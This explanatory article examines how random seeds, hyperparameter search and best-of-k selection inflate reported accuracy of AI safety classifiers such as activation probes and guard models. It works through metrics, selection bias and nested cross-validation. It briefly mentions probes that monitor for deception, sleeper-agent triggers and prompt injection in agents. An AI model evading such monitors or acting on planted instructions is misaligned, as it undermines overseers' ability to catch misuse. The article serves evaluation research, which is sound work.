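# How tuning freedom and seed variance inflate the reported accuracy of safety classifiers

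## Safety classifiers and the accuracy figures reported for them

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, or the internal state of another model, as harmful or harmless, or as deceptive or honest. AI companies run these classifiers alongside chatbots and software agents, often to catch people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. The system may refuse a flagged request, send it to a second classifier, or pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic chose the last option when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of affected sessions below 5% and acknowledges that the classifiers will sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later, an update cut the biology cases by about 85%, according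 to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Developers publish accuracy figures for their classifiers, and other people use these figures to rank them, though the gaps can be tiny. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard ranks first with a score of 84.91 and the older WildGuard second with 84.83. A gap that small could reflect a better method, but it could also come from the random seed used in training, the effort each developer put into tuning, or the choice of test data.

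Most safety classifiers are either activation probes or guard models. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model whose weights stay fixed. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

### How an activation probe works

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation vector for every token, which is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The model has to compute these vectors anyway to reply, so a probe that uses them adds almost no computation.

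Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version. The developer picks one layer, somewhere in the middle of the model, and collects the vectors x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the n tokens of the prompt. Pooling reduces them to a single vector h, here by taking the average. Logistic regression then turns h into a score p between 0 and 1:

h = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

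p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The system flags the prompt if p exceeds a threshold τ. For instance, if w · h + b = 2, then p ≈ 0.88, so the system flags the prompt at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.9. Training finds the w and b that give high p to examples labelled harmful and low p to the rest, by minimising the sum of −log p over the harmful examples and −log(1 − p) over the harmless ones.

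Averaging can miss a dangerous sentence in a very long prompt because one sentence hardly moves the mean. A common remedy keeps the trained w and b but scores each token separately and takes the highest moving average of those scores along the prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained linear probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. The plain averaging probe missed 99.13% of the attacks, while the moving-average version missed 1.73%. But the moving-average version also flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for plain averaging.

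Researchers have trained probes to detect truthfulness, deception and "sleeper agent" behaviour (misconduct that a hidden trigger sets off), among other uses, according to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes using probes to monitor agents for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent will process. Google has put probes into its Gemini models to detect cyber misuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic tested a two-stage system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, in a "shadow" deployment whose verdicts did not affect users. A probe screened every exchange and sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a fine-tuned language model. Together they flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

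### How a guard model works

A guard model starts from a base model, a general-purpose language model that can already follow instructions. The developer collects prompts and responses, labels each one, and continues training the base model until it outputs the right label. This second round of training is called fine-tuning.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* is a typical case. NVIDIA fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 86,000 samples, some labeled by human annotators and some by other language models. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Given a prompt, the model writes its verdict as text, such as "User Safety: unsafe". The verdict still depends on a threshold, because the model assigns a probability to each possible word and normally writes the most likely one. A developer can read the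 probability of "unsafe" and set a different cut-off.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure on a larger scale, with over 1.19 million samples. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, and a small human-labelled set served as a check. Qwen3Guard classifies content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Other well-known guards differ mainly in their base model and data. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta's first Llama Guard is based on Llama-2-7B and WildGuard on Mistral-7B.

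OpenAI combines safety classifiers of several sizes. Small, fast classifiers pick out content on topics such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model called Safety Reasoner reviews it. GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent use this setup, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, and Safety Reasoner also checks the output of the video generator Sora 2.

### Data sets, settings and metrics

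Developers divide their labelled examples into three parts. They fit the classifier's weights on the training set, choose between candidate classifiers on the validation set, and measure the chosen one on the test set, so the test set should not influence the choice. Kramár and colleagues put no prompt in more than one set, and they also drew the test prompts from different sources than the validation prompts.

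A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses rather than one learned in training, such as the layer a probe reads or the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The random seed is the number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different classifier. A configuration is one complete set of choices (data, hyperparameters, seed and threshold), which yields one classifier and one score.

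The common metrics are easiest to see on a tiny invented test set. Suppose it holds four harmful prompts, which a classifier scores at 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and six harmless ones, which it scores at 0.70, 0.55, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the results form this table, known as a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (4) | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless (6) | 2 | 4 |

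Every usual figure follows from these ten prompts.

| Metric | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | Share of all examples labelled correctly | (3 + 4) / 10 | 0.70 |
| Recall | Share of harmful examples that the classifier flags | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless examples that the classifier flags | 2 / 6 | 0.33 |
| Precision | Share of flagged examples that are harmful | 3 / 5 | 0.60 |
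| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 0.67 |
| AUROC | Probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one | 21 / 24 | 0.88 |

AUROC is the only one of these metrics that is computed from the scores themselves, without a threshold. It is the fraction of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. Four harmful and six harmless prompts make 24 pairs. The harmful prompts at 0.95 and 0.80 score higher than all six harmless ones, the one at 0.60 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than four. That is 21 of the 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

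So a single classifier scores anywhere from 0.60 to 0.88 on the same test set, and people loosely call most of these numbers its "accuracy". Papers on guard models tend to report F1, often multiplied by 100. *CHILLGuard* (2026) gives the usual reason, that plain accuracy misleads when the classes are unbalanced. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate but has zero recall.

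### From raw data to a published figure

Between a pile of unlabelled text and a number in a paper, the developer decides, roughly in this order:

1. what counts as harmful, and who or what labels the examples;
2. which examples go into the training, validation and test sets;
3. which base model to fine-tune, or which layer and pooling rule to use for a probe;
4. which hyperparameter values to try;
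5. how many seeds to run;
6. which of the resulting classifiers to keep, and on what data to compare them;
7. where to put the threshold;
8. which public test sets to use, and how to make their labels and the classifier's verdicts match;
9. which metric to print, and how to average it.

The number of possible configurations grows quickly with each setting tuned. Three options each for the layer, pooling rule, learning rate, seed and threshold give 3⁵ = 243 configurations. Real searches may be much smaller. NVIDIA, for example, tried ten combinations, from five learning rates and two LoRA adapter sizes.

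Some of the later steps look clerical. The CHILLGuard team, which builds a guard for Chinese, translated its non-Chinese test sets before scoring. *GLiGuard* (2026) maps the output of rival models onto the benchmark's two labels when they give something other than a yes-or-no judgment.

That kind of mapping can move a headline figure by several points. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in the model's strict mode and as safe in its loose mode. On seven English prompt benchmarks, the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter version average 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 because it took the better mode on each benchmark, as it discloses in a note under the table. A rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, averages 87.0, so Qwen3Guard leads by three points under the team's rule but trails by less than one if either mode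 is used throughout.

The team's rule has some merit, since the benchmarks define harm differently and the two modes exist to handle those differences. But Qwen3Guard had two attempts per benchmark to its rivals' one, and the team used the test labels to choose which attempt counted.

### Three claims that one figure can make

A reported F1 score may describe only the released classifier, the exact weights that anyone can download, in which case it doesn't show how well a retrained copy would do. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives figures of this kind for its open guard models. The smaller model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, has an F1 of 79.9 on ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, and 82.9 on OpenAI's own 2022 moderation set. It gets 43.6% of cases right on an internal test that requires the right label under several policies at once.

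The 85 may instead be an average over repeated runs, which describes the training recipe. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of F1 over three training seeds for each version of its guard, ARBITER. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) averages results over three orderings of the training data for an earlier set of probes and fine-tuned classifiers at Anthropic.

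The 85 may instead be the accuracy of the best of k runs, where researchers train the classifier k times, keep the run that does best on the validation set, and measure that run on the test set. Kramár and colleagues did this with k = 100 for each probe design in their main comparison. The procedure is legitimate and the result measures it fairly, but someone who trains the same probe once should usually expect a somewhat worse result.

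Five invented runs of one recipe, identical except for the seed, show how the claims come apart.

| Run | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 82 |
| 2 | 82 | 83 |
| 3 | 88 | 85 |
| 4 | 80 | 79 |
| 5 | 86 | 86 |

Suppose the developer released run 1, which finished first, and trained the other four later for the paper. The released classifier scores 82, and the training recipe averages 83 across the five runs. Run 3, chosen as the best of the five on validation data, scores 85. All three numbers are correct, and a paper could report any of them as "the F1 of our guard model".

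The best-of-k figure is also hard to interpret unless k is reported. If we picked only two of these runs at random and kept the one with the higher validation score, the figure would be 84.5 on average.

Two larger numbers in the table support none of the three claims. The 88 is run 3's validation score, which overstates the run's accuracy because the developer chose the run for that score. The 86 is run 5's test score, and a developer could choose run 5 over run 3 only by looking at the test results, which would make the test set a second validation set.

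If the developer had released run 3, the first and last claims would both give the figure 85, but they would still lead to different predictions. The released weights will score 85 on that test set every time, whereas another team that repeats the procedure with five new seeds will get a different best run and probably a different score.

Different readers need different accuracy figures. A company that wants to install a guard model needs the accuracy of the weights it will install. A researcher comparing two training methods needs each method's average accuracy across runs. A team that plans to retrain on its own data and has a budget for ten runs needs the best-of-ten figure.

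Published tables often mix averages over several runs with single scores. Islam and colleagues compare ARBITER's three-seed averages with single published scores for most of its rivals. On the WildGuardMix test set, the version trained on WildGuardMix has an average F1 of 89.10, just ahead of GuardReasoner-8B at 89.02 and WildGuard at 88.9. The paper's precision and recall breakdown for that version gives an F1 of 88.87, presumably from one of the three runs. Using that score instead of the average would move ARBITER from first place to third.

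## Why the best result of many trials overstates accuracy

In the invented example of five runs, the winner's F1 fell from 88 on the validation data to 85 on the test data. A drop like this is expected because every score depends on both the classifier's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar examples, and luck in which examples it was scored on. The top scorer in a group is usually somewhat more accurate than the others and also somewhat luckier, and the luck does not carry over to new data. Selection bias is the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true accuracy for this reason.

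### The expected best of k scores

Suppose a developer obtains k independent scores from the same distribution. The highest score is below x only if all k scores are below x, which happens with probability F(x)^k, where F(x) is the probability that a single score is below x. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest score, and averaging x over that density gives its expected value. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) derives the expected best of several training runs in this way. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the result is

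E[best of k] = m + s · c(k), where c(k) = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general formula for any rank, which can be evaluated numerically. The values below come from the table in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
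|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(k) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

If scores average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of three trials should be about 0.909 and the best of a hundred about 0.925. With ten trials, the best score already exceeds the average by about 60% as much as it would with a hundred.

The normal distribution is only an approximation. A few training runs that fail badly will raise s without raising the best score, so the formula predicts too high a maximum. Accuracy also can't exceed 1, which compresses the upper end of the distribution when all the classifiers are very good.

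### Why a shared test set reduces the effect

Developers normally score all their candidates on the same test set, so the candidates share much of their luck. For a classifier with true accuracy p and a test set of n items, the standard deviation of the test noise is

σ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.90 and n = 500, σ is 0.0134. Let r be the correlation between the noise in any two candidates' scores. All candidates share some of this noise. An unusually easy test set, for example, raises every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins. The rest of the noise is specific to each candidate and has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r). Only this part can make a candidate win by luck.

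A correlation of 0.75 means that the candidates mostly fail on the same items. Two classifiers that each get about 50 of the 500 items wrong would share about 39 of those errors. The factor √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 halves the noise that differs between candidates to 0.0067. The noise they share still makes the reported figure uncertain, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

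Candidates also differ in true accuracy. If τ is the standard deviation of those true differences, the variance of the scores around their common level is

s² = τ² + σ²(1 − r)

The winner's score exceeds the average candidate's by s · c(k). Under the normal approximation, the expected fraction of this lead due to luck equals the fraction of the score variance due to noise, σ²(1 − r) / s². That part of the lead disappears on new data, and the rest is a real advantage.

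In one example, 20 candidates have a mean true accuracy of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and the same 500 test items with r = 0.75.

- The noise variance is (0.9 × 0.1 / 500) × 0.25 = 0.000045.
- The variance of the true differences is 0.01² = 0.0001.
- The standard deviation s is √0.000145 = 0.0120.
- The winner's lead is 1.87 × 0.0120 = 0.0225.
- The noise share is 0.000045 / 0.000145 = 31%, so 0.0070 of the lead is spurious.

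The winner therefore scores 0.9225 on average but has a true accuracy of 0.9155. The search did find a better classifier than the average run, but the test score overstates the improvement.

| Case | Winner's lead | Spurious part | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.0225 | 0.0070 | 31% |
| 100 candidates instead of 20 | 0.0302 | 0.0094 | 31% |
| 100 test items instead of 500 | 0.0337 | 0.0233 | 69% |
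| 5,000 test items instead of 500 | 0.0191 | 0.0008 | 4% |
| Uncorrelated noise (r = 0) | 0.0312 | 0.0201 | 64% |
| No true differences (τ = 0) | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 100% |

The size of the test set affects the bias far more than the number of candidates does. Five times as many candidates add only 0.0024 to the bias, whereas ten times as many test items remove nearly all of it. In the last row, where all the candidates are equally good, the winner's lead is smaller but the bias is larger, because only luck separates the candidates' scores. Choosing among random seeds is similar if the seed has little effect on true accuracy.

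In the first case the bias is 0.7 percentage points. The gap between LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard in the ranking quoted earlier was 0.08 points, though that was measured in F1 rather than accuracy. However, *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a computational chemistry paper, notes that the bias may be absent or negligible when a researcher compares only a few stable models.

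### Which score the developer reports

The bias depends on whether the developer reports the same score used to choose among the trials. Suppose the developer in the worked example has two separate sets of 500 items from the same source, one for validation and one for testing.

| Procedure | Average reported accuracy | True accuracy of the chosen classifier | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on the test set, report that test score | 0.9225 | 0.9155 | 0.0070 |
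| Choose on the validation set, report the validation score | 0.9225 | 0.9155 | 0.0070 |
| Choose on the validation set, report a fresh test score | 0.9155 | 0.9155 | 0 |

The first two procedures are statistically identical, but readers can discount a score labelled "validation" and have no such warning when it is labelled "test". Kramár and colleagues used the third procedure for their best-of-100 probes. Its result is still noisy, but it is not biased upward.

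Few developers know the values of τ and r they would need to calculate the bias and subtract it instead of using a fresh test set. In addition, *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that no estimator of the best candidate's true performance is unbiased for every set of score distributions.

However, a fresh test set leaves fewer labelled examples for validation, and a small validation set makes it harder to choose the best classifier. With 100 validation items in the worked example, the chosen classifier's real advantage falls from 0.0155 to 0.0104. Someone with a few hundred labelled examples of a rare kind of harm may not have enough for three separate sets.

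### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation gets more use out of a small dataset. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts called folds, trains the classifier on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test fold once. The average of the five scores estimates how well the training method works. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to distinguish clearly between using this average to choose a model and using it to assess one.

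A developer who uses one average for both purposes gets the selection bias described above. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, demonstrated this on data that contained no signal. Each simulated dataset had 40 samples, 20 per class, with 6,000 random features unrelated to the class, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new samples. Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier on at least 1,000 such datasets and recorded the lowest cross-validated error each time. This error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for support vector machines. On more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 points too low.

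Suppose that k settings are equally good, and that each estimated error is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. If the estimates are independent, the lowest one falls below the true value with probability 1 − (1/2)^k, which is about 97% for five settings.

Nested cross-validation removes this bias by treating the tuning as part of the training. With five folds and 20 configurations, it works as follows:

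1. Set one fold aside as the outer test fold.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other four folds for each of the 20 configurations, and pick the best.
3. Train a classifier with that configuration on all four folds.
4. Score it on the outer test fold, which has played no part in the choice.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside, and average the five outer scores.

The average measures the whole procedure of tuning and then training rather than any single configuration, since tuning may select a different configuration in each of the five rounds. To get a classifier to deploy, the developer runs the tuning once more on all the data.

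On data with no real signal, Varma and Simon's nested cross-validation gave an error estimate of 54.2% for shrunken centroids, while the true error was 50.0%. On data with a real signal, the estimate for support vector machines was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%. Both estimates were too high, which Varma and Simon attribute to the slightly smaller training sets inside the loop.

The main drawback is the extra training. With five inner folds, the example above takes 505 training runs, compared with 100 for ordinary cross-validation. That is practical for a linear probe on stored activations but hardly for a guard model with billions of parameters, so guard developers have to rely on a separate test set.

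*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) measured the bias on 13 standard datasets. It compared nested cross-validation with a common shortcut, in which the researcher tunes once on all the data and then cross-validates with the settings fixed. The shortcut gave a lower error rate on every dataset. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. It was largest on a breast cancer dataset, where the error rate was 26.28% with the shortcut and 27.47% with nested cross-validation.

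A biased tuning procedure can produce the wrong ranking even when every classifier in a comparison uses it. Cawley and Talbot tested another popular shortcut, which tunes on the first five of many data splits and reuses the median settings for all of them. Three classifiers that were practically tied under the nested procedure no longer looked equally good, because the shortcut helped kernel ridge regression more than the others. On a heart disease dataset, it lowered that classifier's measured error by 1.01 points and a rival's by 0.27. In a further experiment, the shortcut helped most when the method for choosing settings was least reliable.

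Heavy tuning can also make the classifier itself less accurate. Cawley and Talbot tuned hyperparameters step by step to reduce the cross-validated error on 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 examples each. The cross-validated error fell throughout, but the true error began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps because the hyperparameters were overfitting the sample.

### Measurements on 2,047 tabular datasets

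*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports the largest measurement of these effects. It covers 2,047 public two-class tabular datasets, with a median size of about 1,900 rows. On each dataset, Roth ran 5-fold cross-validation twice with the same folds, once correctly and once with one deliberate flaw, and recorded the difference in AUROC.

In one experiment, the flawed version picked whichever of k configurations scored best on the test data, while the sound version picked one configuration at random. The configurations came from a pool of 19 random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees.

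| Configurations compared (k) | Average change in AUROC | Datasets with an increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.002 | 33% |
| 5 | +0.022 | 84% |
| 10 | +0.040 | 92% |
| 19 | +0.044 | 92% |

Picking among ten configurations on the test data thus added 0.040, which corresponds to the winner's whole lead in the worked example. Only part of this lead is selection bias that would vanish on new data, because the best of ten configurations really is better than a random one.

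The average change in the first row should be zero, because with a single configuration there is nothing to select. Roth attributes the −0.021 to noise, but noise should nearly cancel out over 2,047 datasets, and this average is about 25 standard errors below zero. The two versions must also differ in some other way, so the exact size of the 0.040 is doubtful.

Roth compared the best score across random seeds with the average score over the same seeds. The best of ten seeds was 0.045 higher on average, and 92% of the datasets showed an increase. A second experiment, on 1,965 datasets, varied the number of seeds and examined two algorithms separately. Logistic regression showed no effect for any number of seeds, because its training reaches the same single best solution from every seed. The random forest results closely follow the formula s · c(k) with s = 0.0104.

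| Seeds tried | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured increase, random forest | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 0.0104 · c(k) | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.026 |

The two experiments' figures for the best of ten seeds differ by almost a factor of three (0.045 and 0.016). The lower figure seems more reliable for random forests because it belongs to a series of results that fits the theory.

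Roth also repeated both kinds of selection on samples of different sizes, with ten seeds in the seed test.

| Rows | Picking configurations on test data | Picking the best of 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 |
| 1,000 | +0.048 | +0.056 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

The seed effect nearly disappears by 5,000 rows, while the configuration effect levels off and is still 0.035 at 100,000 rows. Roth interprets this to mean that seeds differ only by noise, which shrinks as data grows, whereas some algorithms really are better than others. Using the seed effect as a measure of noise, Roth estimates that noise accounts for about 90% of the configuration effect near the median dataset size and 8% at 100,000 rows. This estimate assumes that all seeds produce equally accurate models, which Roth acknowledges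 not having checked.

The 5,000-row threshold also deserves some caution. Noise of this kind should shrink with the square root of the number of rows, so going from 2,000 to 5,000 rows should cut the seed effect by a factor of about 1.6, but it fell by a factor of eight. The results for up to 2,000 rows come from 239 datasets and those for more rows come from 152 larger datasets, so the change of datasets may explain much of the drop.

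In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) measured how much three other errors raised AUROC on eight tabular datasets. Copying test examples into the training data added 0.015, using test labels to select input features added 0.019, and using test labels to encode categories added 0.024. Careless selection among configurations or seeds appears to be at least as serious on such data.

Nobody yet knows whether Roth's numbers hold for safety classifiers, because the experiments included no text or neural networks. Roth describes the transfer to text as an open question. The row counts don't carry over either. Roth's training and test data grow together, but a guard model may train on tens of thousands of examples and be tested on a few hundred. Its seed effect could stay large even with that much training data, because the noise in a score depends on the number of test items. The zero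 seed effect for logistic regression probably applies to simple linear probes, provided that training runs to completion on the same data each time. Fine-tuned guard models aren't guaranteed to have zero seed effect, and direct measurements of their seed variation are a better guide than results from tabular data.

### The expected-best-of-k curve

A developer who has already trained many classifiers can estimate the effect of selection from the actual scores, without assuming a normal distribution. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose a curve that gives the expected best validation score for every budget from one run up to the number of runs performed. Let B be that number, and sort the validation scores from lowest to highest as v₁, v₂, …, v_B. The estimated best of k runs is

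V(k) = Σ vᵢ · [(i/B)^k − ((i − 1)/B)^k], summed over i = 1, …, B

The term in brackets is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of k scores drawn at random with replacement from the B scores. When k = 1, the formula gives the average of the B scores.

Those repeated draws make the estimate too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. Drawing the same run twice wastes a draw, whereas a developer with a budget of k would train k separate classifiers. Their corrected version averages the maximum over all sets of k different runs:

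U(k) = Σ vᵢ · C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(B, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The invented runs from the previous section, with validation scores of 80, 82, 84, 86 and 88, give the following values. The last column shows the result of applying the corrected weights to the same runs' test scores, still sorted by validation score.

| k | Original estimate, V(k) | Corrected estimate, U(k) | Expected test F1 of the chosen run |
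|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| 2 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.0 |
| 4 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 85.2 |
| 5 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 85.0 |

The validation curve contains selection bias because it plots the same scores used to choose the classifier. In this example, it rises by four points from one run to five, while the expected test score rises by only two. For someone who plans to train k classifiers and keep one, the test column gives a better forecast of accuracy, provided that the test scores did not influence the choice.

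Tang and colleagues found that the downward bias can reverse a comparison between models. In a simulation based on real document classification results, with 25 runs per model, the original estimate on average ranked the weaker of two networks first for budgets of 20 to 25 runs. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who proposed the original estimate, replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) that the corrected estimate varies more from one set of runs to the next. In their simulation with 30 runs, the original estimate had the smaller average squared error. When they compared two real models at budgets of 15 to 30 runs, the corrected estimate picked the wrong model more often.

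The dispute matters mainly when k is close to B, where the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on the few highest scores. At k = B, it equals the highest score observed. With 100 runs, the two formulas give nearly the same curves. A developer who wants to know the expected best of ten would therefore get a better estimate by training several times that many classifiers, if the budget allows. Both formulas also assume independent runs, such as new seeds or randomly drawn hyperparameters, so they don't fit searches where each result guides the next attempt, as in most tuning by hand.

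Which of two models ranks higher can depend on how many hyperparameter settings are tried. *Show Your Work* compares logistic regression with a small neural network on sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment, using 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression has the higher expected best score with up to ten settings, and the neural network has the higher one with more. In another case, a published question-answering model needed about 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, before its expected best score matched the reported one. Yet of 50 randomly chosen language-processing papers from a 2018 conference, only 10% reported the number of trials.

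## How much accuracy changes with the random seed

The gain from choosing the best of k runs is proportional to s, the standard deviation of the runs' scores. When the runs differ only in their random seed, s is close to zero for some safety classifiers and large enough to reorder a ranking for others.

### What the seed controls

A training program gets its random numbers from a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting value. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the data, and the pattern of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network at each training step to limit overfitting.

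| Classifier | What the seed can change | Effect on the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised logistic regression on stored activations | Initial weights, order of examples | Almost none |
| MLP or attention probe | Initial weights, order of examples, dropout | Usually small, sometimes large |
| Guard model fine-tuned with LoRA | Initial values of the added weights, order of examples, dropout | Tenths of an F1 point to about one point |

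An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe passes the activations through a small neural network to compute a score. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, whereas the simplest probes average over all tokens.

Logistic regression escapes the seed because of the shape of its loss. Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, so training minimises

L(w, b) = −Σ log(probability given to the correct label) + λ‖w‖²

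This function is strictly convex, which means that the loss halfway between any two different sets of weights is lower than the average of their losses. If two sets both had the lowest possible loss, the point halfway between them would have an even lower loss, which is impossible. So there is only one best set of weights, and training that runs to completion reaches it from any starting point.

Activation vectors have thousands of entries, so a linear probe can often separate a few hundred training examples perfectly. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss would then keep falling as the weights grew, and the result would depend on where training started and when it stopped.

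MLPs have no such guarantee. If we swap two hidden units of an MLP along with their connections, it computes the same function from a different list of weights. But averaging the two lists makes the two units identical, which usually gives a worse classifier, so the loss can't be a single bowl. It has many low points, some of which give the same classifier while others give different ones, and the initial weights influence which one training reaches. Attention probes have the same problem because their learned weights multiply one another.

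Every training run of a guard model starts from the same base model weights. LoRA normally gives half of its added weights random values and sets the other half to zero, so all the runs behave identically at first and diverge during training.

Papers also use "seed" for the number that decides which examples go into the training and test sets. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use it in both senses in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. They fine-tuned a guard with five seeds on identical data, but in their main experiments they used ten seeds, each producing a new split. A standard deviation across splits includes the effect of changing both the training and test examples, so even a regularised linear probe will vary.

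### Early evidence from BERT

Most of the early evidence on fine-tuning comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four standard datasets, changing only the seed. The best runs did substantially better than earlier published results. The initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples contributed about equally to the variation.

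*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2021) traced the instability between random seeds to optimisation. In failed runs, the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, almost vanished, and the model did not learn the task. The failures were not explained by small datasets or by the loss of what BERT had learned earlier, the causes other researchers had proposed. A small learning rate, a standard correction in the optimiser and more passes over the data made fine-tuning much more stable. Some variation remained even among runs that fitted the training data equally well.

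Single BERT models also varied too much in Risch and Krestel's (2020) work on content moderation. In *Bagging BERT Models for Robust Aggression Identification*, they therefore trained many copies of BERT on random resamples of a small dataset and combined their predictions.

### One hundred seeds per probe

Kramár and colleagues ran the largest seed experiment on safety probes, which produced their best-of-100 figures. Each training step used the whole training set, so the order of examples had no effect and the seeds could differ mainly in their initial weights. The researchers chose one seed for each probe architecture by validation loss and reported its test loss. "Loss" here is a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

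To measure the benefit of choosing a seed, Kramár and colleagues compared the chosen seed with the one that ranked in the middle on validation loss. The chosen seed's test loss was lower by 0.008 on average across architectures, but the median reduction was only 0.003, so a few architectures must have gained far more than the rest. Among middle-ranked seeds, the best architecture had a test loss of 0.025 and the plain averaging probe had 0.064. That 0.039 gap is 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed and about five times the average gain. Kramár and colleagues advise developers to prioritize architecture over seed searches, though the averaging probe is a weak baseline, which makes the gap look large.

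Although the averaging probe is linear, its test loss was slightly lower for the chosen seed (0.062) than for the middle one (0.064). This is consistent with the argument from convexity, because the researchers trained every probe for a fixed 1,000 passes over the data, which may stop short of the single best solution.

Only the validation data determined the choice of seed, so the chosen seed's test score is a fair measure of that probe, and the extra 99 runs take little compute for a small probe on stored activations. Kramár and colleagues also plotted the lowest test loss that any of the 100 seeds reached, which was often much lower than the chosen seed's. A reader could easily mistake this for the accuracy that the architecture achieves with a good seed. Nobody can identify that seed without looking at the test results, so reporting its score would bring back selection bias.

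Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might help select a seed that performs closer to the best one. Their validation data covered false alarms on short ordinary prompts and misses on short attacks. The test data also included long prompts, multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks and harmless questions about cybersecurity. Classifiers trained with different seeds can perform equally well on short prompts but very differently on long ones.

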